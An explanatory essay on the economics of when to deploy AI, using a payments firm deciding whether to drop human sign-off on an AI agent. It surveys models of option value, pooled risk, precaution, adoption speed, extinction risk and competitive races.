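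Waiting loses the firm $0.5m if the agent is sound. If the agent is flawed, waiting saves $3.0m when failure is reversible and $6.0m when it isn't. Weighted by probability, the expected loss from waiting is $0.45m, and the expected saving is $0.30m for a reversible failure and $0.60m for an irreversible one. Deploying now is better if the chance of a flaw is below one in seven when failure is reversible, or below one in thirteen when it is irreversible. When failure is irreversible, each extra year in the horizon adds $0.30m to the expected advantage of waiting.

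### The value of keeping a choice open

Without the test, the board would learn nothing during the first year, and removing sign-off after that would make the two years worth 1.0 + 1.15 = $2.15m. The test raises this to $2.45m. The extra $0.30m is the option value, the benefit of keeping the choice open until the board knows more. A board that overlooked the option value would compare $2.15m with the $2.3m from deploying at once, and would deploy at once even if it could never undo a failure.

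The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing wild land in 1974, and Claude Henry made it independently the same year. A developer can still build next year on land left alone this year, but nobody can turn a flooded valley back into a forest. Henry showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. The argument doesn't assume that the planner dislikes risk, and the calculation for the payments board doesn't assume that the board does.

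Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an average profit of $600 in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the company should wait even though building now would be profitable on average.

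Option value depends on learning something and then acting on it. If the 10% were an independent risk each year, a test would reveal nothing and waiting would cost $0.15m. If a test never rejects sound agents but misses some flawed ones, it has to catch more than half of the flawed ones for waiting to beat irreversible deployment. The board also has to act on the result. If there is more than a one-in-three chance that it keeps sign-off in place after an agent passes the test, waiting is worth less than deploying now, even when failure is irreversible.

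A firm can have reason to wait even if the agent is perfectly safe. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait for better technology. A system installed today captures only a share of next year's improvement, written ρ. If deploying teaches the firm nothing, faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying whenever:

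> chance that the firm will want to deploy next year > ρ

If a firm has an 80% chance of wanting next year's agent and its installed system would capture 40% of the improvement, faster progress favours waiting. Building the system so that the underlying model is easy to swap raises the share captured, ρ, and weakens the case for delay.

Tewari, who works at an investment firm, also finds that a pilot is better than waiting only when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. Tewari's model leaves out competitors and assumes that pilots save no money while they run. A trial under sign-off would save money in the payments firm, where the agent already saves $1.0m a year.

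### Pooling many gambles

A firm can also be too cautious because it considers its many decisions one at a time, as Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A manager who judges each gamble separately may reject it for fear of a loss, even though gains elsewhere in the company would probably cover that loss.

In *Misbehaving* (2015), Richard Thaler describes teaching a class to a media company's chief executive and 23 of its managers. He asked the managers whether they would accept a project for their own division with an even chance of making $2m or losing $1m, and only three said yes. The chief executive wanted all 23 projects. Together they would make $11.5m on average, and if their results were independent, the company would have less than a 5% chance of losing money overall. But a manager might be fired if the project failed and would get a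 modest reward if it succeeded.

The payments firm would need more projects than that to get the same protection, because its loss is rare and large. Suppose 23 subsidiaries remove sign-off for a year and their agents fail independently. The group gains $3.45m on average compared with keeping sign-off, but it still has about a 19% chance of doing worse. With 100 subsidiaries, that chance falls to about 7%.

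If all 23 subsidiaries use copies of the same agent, a flaw in one is probably present in all. The group then faces a single gamble 23 times as large, with a 10% chance of losing $46m. If a loss of $10m would bankrupt the group, a shared flaw raises the chance of bankruptcy from below one in ten million with independent agents to 10%, although the average gain is the same. Bankruptcy also ends the series of gambles, so later successes can't make up for it. Pooling therefore supports letting subsidiaries try different, small uses of AI, but offers little support for giving the same agent wide powers everywhere.

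Kahneman and Lovallo also identified an opposite error. Managers who treat a project as unique also ignore how similar projects turned out, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. If the finance director's 10% estimate should be 15%, each further subsidiary that removes sign-off makes the group worse off on average. A company that corrects its managers' timidity without checking their forecasts could therefore end up worse off.

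### The precautionary principle

Under the mild version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions in effect allow an activity only once it has been shown to be safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because inaction is risky too. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. In the payments firm, removing sign-off could let an agent pay a fraudster, but keeping it means relying on tired clerks who miss forged invoices. If the principle were applied to both risks, it would forbid both removing sign-off and keeping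 it. Sunstein thinks it seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, partly through loss aversion. A risk-first memo that covers only the agent's dangers would likewise overlook the risks of keeping sign-off.

Sunstein does support extra protection against catastrophes and irreversible harm, provided that regulators count its costs and the new risks it creates. The two-year calculation meets that condition because it includes the costs of both acting and waiting, although it omits the forgeries that clerks miss. Waiting is still the better choice in that calculation when the loss can't be stopped.

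### How fast should a whole economy adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best policy in the model is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up later.

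In one example, the initial chance that the technology is harmful is 20%, and the harm takes 20 years on average to appear if it is. If no harm appears, the chance falls by Bayes' rule to about 13% after ten years and 3% after 40. Half of the sectors can't switch back to the old technology, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces with the new one. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power. When the damage is small relative to output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

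Those decades of delay depend heavily on the model's inputs. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which improves by 2% a year, so delaying adoption early on has little downside. Learning also takes the same time however many sectors adopt. The payments firm's agent, by contrast, would already save an extra $0.5m a year if it ran without sign-off, and the firm can test it in months.

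The model's conclusion about private firms carries over more easily. Firms adopt too early when other people bear part of the damage. Suppose a flawed agent also costs suppliers $2.0m in the first year, perhaps by leaking their bank details. When the firm can reverse the failure, deploying now is still worth $2.6m to the firm, which is more than the $2.45m from waiting. But deploying now is worth only $2.4m to the firm and its suppliers together, so waiting would be better for them as a group.

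#### Learning in the laboratory or in use

Changing the assumption about learning can reverse the advice. In Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, people may discover harm only by using AI, and the more they use it, the sooner they find out. With b as the yearly benefit, d as the damage if AI is harmful, μ as the chance of harm and δ as the weight on the second year, full reversible adoption is worthwhile when:

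> b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the average result in the first year. The last is the benefit in the second year, which arrives only if the first year revealed no harm. In the payments firm, b is $0.5m, the extra saving from a sound agent. A flawed agent leaves the firm $3.0m worse off than sign-off does, so d is $3.5m. With δ at 1, removing sign-off is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is below 25%, although the first year loses money on average if that chance is above 14%. The firm accepts that loss because it has no other way to find out whether the agent is flawed. If it could run the test under sign-off instead, the limit would fall to 14%.

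The table shows how the chance to learn changes early adoption, according to Gans. Here, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster or unchanged for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower or unchanged for optimists; no change for pessimists |

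Laboratory tests work best when a system behaves the same way in real use. A payments firm can plant forged invoices to learn whether its AI agent recognises known kinds of forgery. But this won't show how criminals will adapt once they know that no clerk is checking, so the firm also needs evidence from real use.

In an article for Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, and ways to make adoption more reversible. A shared flaw makes the argument for pooling fail, but it also makes such experiments more informative. Suppose the 23 subsidiaries use the same agent, a flaw would show within a year, and no subsidiary that has removed sign-off can bring it back. Removing sign-off everywhere at once is worth 23 × $2.3m = $52.9m over two years. If one subsidiary goes first and the others follow only if no flaw appears, the total is $56.2m, almost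 as much as the $56.35m from making every subsidiary wait for a perfect test.

### When the loss is everyone's life

Some economists have asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. Their answers depend on what people gain.

In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so using AI for another year is worthwhile only if:

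> yearly risk of extinction × 6 < 10%

In this model, a 1% risk is worth accepting but a 2% risk is not. As people grow richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, so society should eventually stop taking the risk. When it should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. At a 1% yearly risk, if the appeal fades slowly, people would continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total risk of about one in three. Under the more usual assumption that it fades faster, they would stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%.

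The answer changes if AI also saves lives, because the value of extra life doesn't diminish the way the value of extra consumption does. Jones (2025) reports in a presentation that even very risk-averse people would accept a 25% risk to halve death rates. Society can also spend money to reduce the risk, rather than only decide whether to accept it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year would be justified in most of the scenarios considered, even with no weight on future generations. Estimates of how much people will pay for safety imply that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person.

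Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case here for accepting danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something else. The simplest model gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it cures ageing. With x as the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

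> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. But the comparison is between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the danger over time, waiting may be better still. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay, which produces these results when the only aim is to maximise the remaining years of people now alive:

| Chance of extinction if launched today | Danger falls 1% a year | Danger falls 10% a year | Danger falls 50% a year |
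|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If safety research progresses very slowly, an early launch is usually better, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. If it progresses quickly, a short wait is enough. In a fuller model, researchers learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study, so the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If researchers can also test the system, they should launch early if it keeps passing and delay if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This is much like the proposal in the conditional payments memo.

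These results count only people alive today. Bostrom notes that including all future generations can justify very long delays, because they would lose everything to extinction but little to a late launch. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that people who care only about their own survival should accept more danger than humanity as a whole should. The 1,400-year figure is also an assumption about what superintelligence would do. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper supports "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Bostrom's paper makes no policy recommendation and lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development into secret military programmes.

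A board can apply the structure of the argument to its payments policy by considering how dangerous the present situation is and how quickly waiting would improve the odds, though it can't take the policy itself from any of these figures.

### Competitors

The two-year calculation leaves out competition from rivals. If a year's delay would cost the firm more than $0.15m in lost business, deploying now beats waiting even when failure is irreversible. The potential loss makes early deployment more attractive financially but doesn't make the agent any safer, and if every firm reasons this way, they all become less careful.

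Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on skill rather than on skimping on safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

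Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now has a more dangerous system, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at:

> s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety. The next table gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity (e = 1), calculated from the model's formulas.

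| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, knowing more about skill raises the danger because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. A leader with a large lead can afford to be careful, but the danger added by close races outweighs the danger removed by large leads. Ignorance is always safest, but the order of the other two cases can change. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a great deal, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

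Having more teams usually raises the danger too, except in the middle row at μ = 10. When teams know only their own skill, just the weak ones gamble, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

Teams in the model learn about one another's skill, not about methods for preventing disasters, so the model doesn't justify secrecy about safety. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. The modelled race is also unusually harsh, because one team wins everything and nobody can slow down after seeing a warning sign. By contrast, two payments companies can both survive, and customers may leave the one whose agent loses their money. Technology executives' stated fear of underinvesting fits the model better, because they expect the leader to gain a great deal.

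#### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead to make its system safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a developer can keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. The year stands for the time a rival would need to catch up.

At full speed, development takes 18 months, so the developer has 30 months in all. To meet the ceiling, it must cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months using all the company's computing power. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), the developer cannot keep both promises under any plan.

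Gan examines a plan to do the safety research first and then follow the full-speed schedule. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for further safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. These figures come from one forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The model also represents the rival only as a deadline, so the rival never reacts.

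### Experiments on averting a shared loss

In race models, everyone calculates perfectly. Manfred Milinski and co-authors (2008) tested what people do when a group must make sacrifices to avoid a common loss. They gave each student in a group of six €40 and let them pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start.

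| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

Each participant in the experiment started with €40, and a fair contribution was €20. At a 10% risk, someone who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, so members of those groups had good reason not to contribute. At a 90% risk, paying nothing left €4 on average, yet half of the groups still failed to reach the target. Some members held back in the hope that others would pay, and a group that fell a few euros short faced the same risk as one that paid nothing. Companies that face a rare AI disaster are closer to the 10% groups. Joint restraint could still be worthwhile if the disaster would cost far more than preventing it, but the experiment gives little reason to expect such restraint to arise by itself.

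Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty affects whether groups contribute enough to prevent a catastrophe. Most groups prevented it when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, and uncertainty about how bad it would be made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when they knew only a range for the required amount. When the amount is known, a member whose contribution completes the total saves the whole group, but when it is uncertain, each contribution only slightly improves the odds, so members are tempted to leave the effort to others.

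Nobody knows how much autonomy AI systems can have before an industry suffers a serious shared failure, so companies are in a harder situation than they would be if they knew. An agreed limit, such as no unsupervised payment above $50,000 to a new supplier, would make it easy to see who was complying, but it would not show where the real danger begins.

Framing can also affect cooperation. James Andreoni (1995) gave students money to divide between themselves and a group project. He told some students that investing in the project helped the others, and told the rest that investing for themselves hurt the others. The payoffs were identical, but students given the first explanation contributed about a third of their money, compared with about a sixth for those given the second. An industry body might therefore get more restraint by telling firms that sign-off protects everyone's payments than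 by telling them that removing it endangers other firms. However, the experiment tested generosity among students, and company boards also answer to their owners.

### One firm among ten

Suppose ten payments firms are each considering a different AI agent, and each agent has a 10% chance of having a flaw. If any agent fails, banks suspend automatic payments for the whole industry, which costs every firm L on top of the losses already counted. Each firm could reverse its own failure, so deploying now rather than waiting for a test is worth $0.15m to it, before counting the shared loss.

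If all ten firms deploy, the chance of a suspension is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A single firm that waits lowers it only to 61%, so waiting alone pays only if L exceeds about $3.9m. If all ten wait, the chance falls to zero, and each firm is better off than if all had deployed, provided L exceeds about $0.23m.

With L at $1m, every firm would gain from joint restraint, but a firm that expected the others to wait would still do better by deploying. Firms would therefore keep to an agreement to wait only if it were enforced, for example by a regulation or a condition set by the banks. With L at $2m, a firm would want to do whatever the others did, whether that was waiting or deploying. A credible promise might then be enough, which is one reason for AI developers to make their safety commitments conditional on what rivals do. If all ten firms used the same flawed agent, one firm's restraint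 would not prevent the suspension.

Restraint by one firm still makes sense where that firm bears most of the loss, because it gets the benefit of restraint whatever its rivals do. A firm with a lead also has time for a delay that a follower doesn't. Bostrom regards a pause by the front-runner as relatively attractive, since it needs no new authority to enforce and ends when a competitor catches up. A payments firm without a lead could look for restraint that takes little time, such as keeping enough trained clerks to restore sign-off within a day. In the two-year calculation, the ability to go back is worth $0.3m to a firm that deploys now, so it should be willing to pay up to that much to keep the clerks.
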